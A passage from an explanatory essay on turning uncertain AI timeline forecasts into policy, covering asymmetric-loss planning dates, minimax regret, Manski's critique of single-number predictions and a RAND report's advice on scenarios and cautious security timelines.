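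If the measure is ready early, the government pays for staff and equipment it doesn't need yet. If it is late, the public is unprotected. The table shows the expected loss from each choice, in arbitrary units, under three assumptions about the loss for each month early or late.

| Measure ready after | Late costs 9, early costs 1 | Both cost 1 | Late costs 1, early costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 6.0 | 6.0 | 24.0 |
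| 16 months | 13.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| 25 months | 72.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The best choice is 11 months in the first case, 16 in the second and 25 in the third, though the probabilities never change. In general, the planner should accept a chance of being late equal to

cost of a month early / (cost of a month early + cost of a month late)

That is 10%, 50% and 80% in the three cases. The median date is best only if both mistakes are equally bad. The average date, 17 months, would give a loss of 20 units in the first case, more than three times the loss from the best choice.

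The last column might describe a strict rule that blocks useful products. Sarma and colleagues present both sides. Dangerous AI that arrives before safeguards could do severe and obvious harm, and early spending on testing and expertise would be useful anyway. But premature regulation can favour large companies over small ones and prevent research, a loss nobody can measure. They also warn that the argument about unequal harms, taken to extremes, can justify almost any spending on precautions.

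The right amount of caution depends on the decision, so it shouldn't be built into the estimate. Suppose an analyst reports a doubling time of 107 days, the bottom of METR's interval for models since 2023, as a safe figure. A minister who mistakes it for a best guess and shortens it by a fifth, also to be safe, will plan for 86 days, which is faster than any trend METR published in January. If the analyst had reported the range, the minister would have applied the caution only once.

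Some planners will not accept any probabilities for the three dates. For such cases, Manski has defended minimax regret, a rule that chooses the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. If each month late is a loss of 9 units and each month early a loss of 1, the rule chooses to be ready after 12.4 months. The most the government could then lose is 12.6 units, by being either 1.4 months late or 12.6 months early. The rule needs no probabilities, but it uses only the earliest and latest dates, so someone still has to decide which forecasts are plausible enough to include.

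### Refusing to choose

Manski has also made the best-known case against single numbers in policy. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), he criticises analysts who give exact predictions that their evidence can't support. One of his examples is the US Congressional Budget Office, which predicted in March 2010, without giving a range, that new health care laws would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Manski calls this "conventional certitude", meaning that everyone agrees to treat a number as accurate because the policy process requires one. He also repeats a possibly apocryphal story in which President Lyndon Johnson tells an economist that ranges are for cattle and demands a number. Manski recommends publishing intervals instead.

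*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further, arguing that governments should disregard estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, because there are no similar past events to learn from and no accepted theory to calculate from, and pooling many forecasts doesn't help if the forecasters share the same biases. The essay recommends policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that such policies should also do some good if the risk is high. This is a fair objection, because a test that uses only the low end of the range favours doing little. The essay's argument is much weaker for doubling times, which have been measured for years. The essay also describes forecasts of AI milestones as more achievable and more useful than forecasts of extinction.

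RAND's advice is less drastic. Sarma and colleagues would keep forecasts but use them to build scenarios, and they rate specific dates as the least robust kind of evidence, well below trends in computing power and investment. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a date would change under a different policy, because officials can't decide what to do from a probability alone. They also sort policies by how much timing matters. They say governments should fund research and expertise whatever the forecast, and base help for workers on observed changes in the labour market. Although they advise against single dates, they recommend a cautious value for security, "the shorter of plausible timelines", because mistakes there could be most serious.

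Sarma and colleagues disclose that GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus did most of the drafting of the report, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. This doesn't make the advice wrong, and the disclosure lets readers judge for themselves. But the report also recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, which include the companies that made these three models. Readers who adopt RAND's view because of its authority are relying largely on the human checking.

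A more practical objection is that planners still need a number to set budgets and deadlines. For an agency that needs three years to build a secure testing facility, the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 determines whether it can finish in time. Sarma and colleagues call this difference "a distinction of limited operational consequence", which may be true for an agency deciding whether to take the subject seriously.

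Waiting for a trigger doesn't always solve this either. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years of legislative and administrative work, so governments have to build them before they see any job losses, and that means putting a year in the budget. Officials can choose that year using the range of forecasts and the consequences of being early or late, as in the example above, and publish it as a planning date without claiming that the technology will arrive then.
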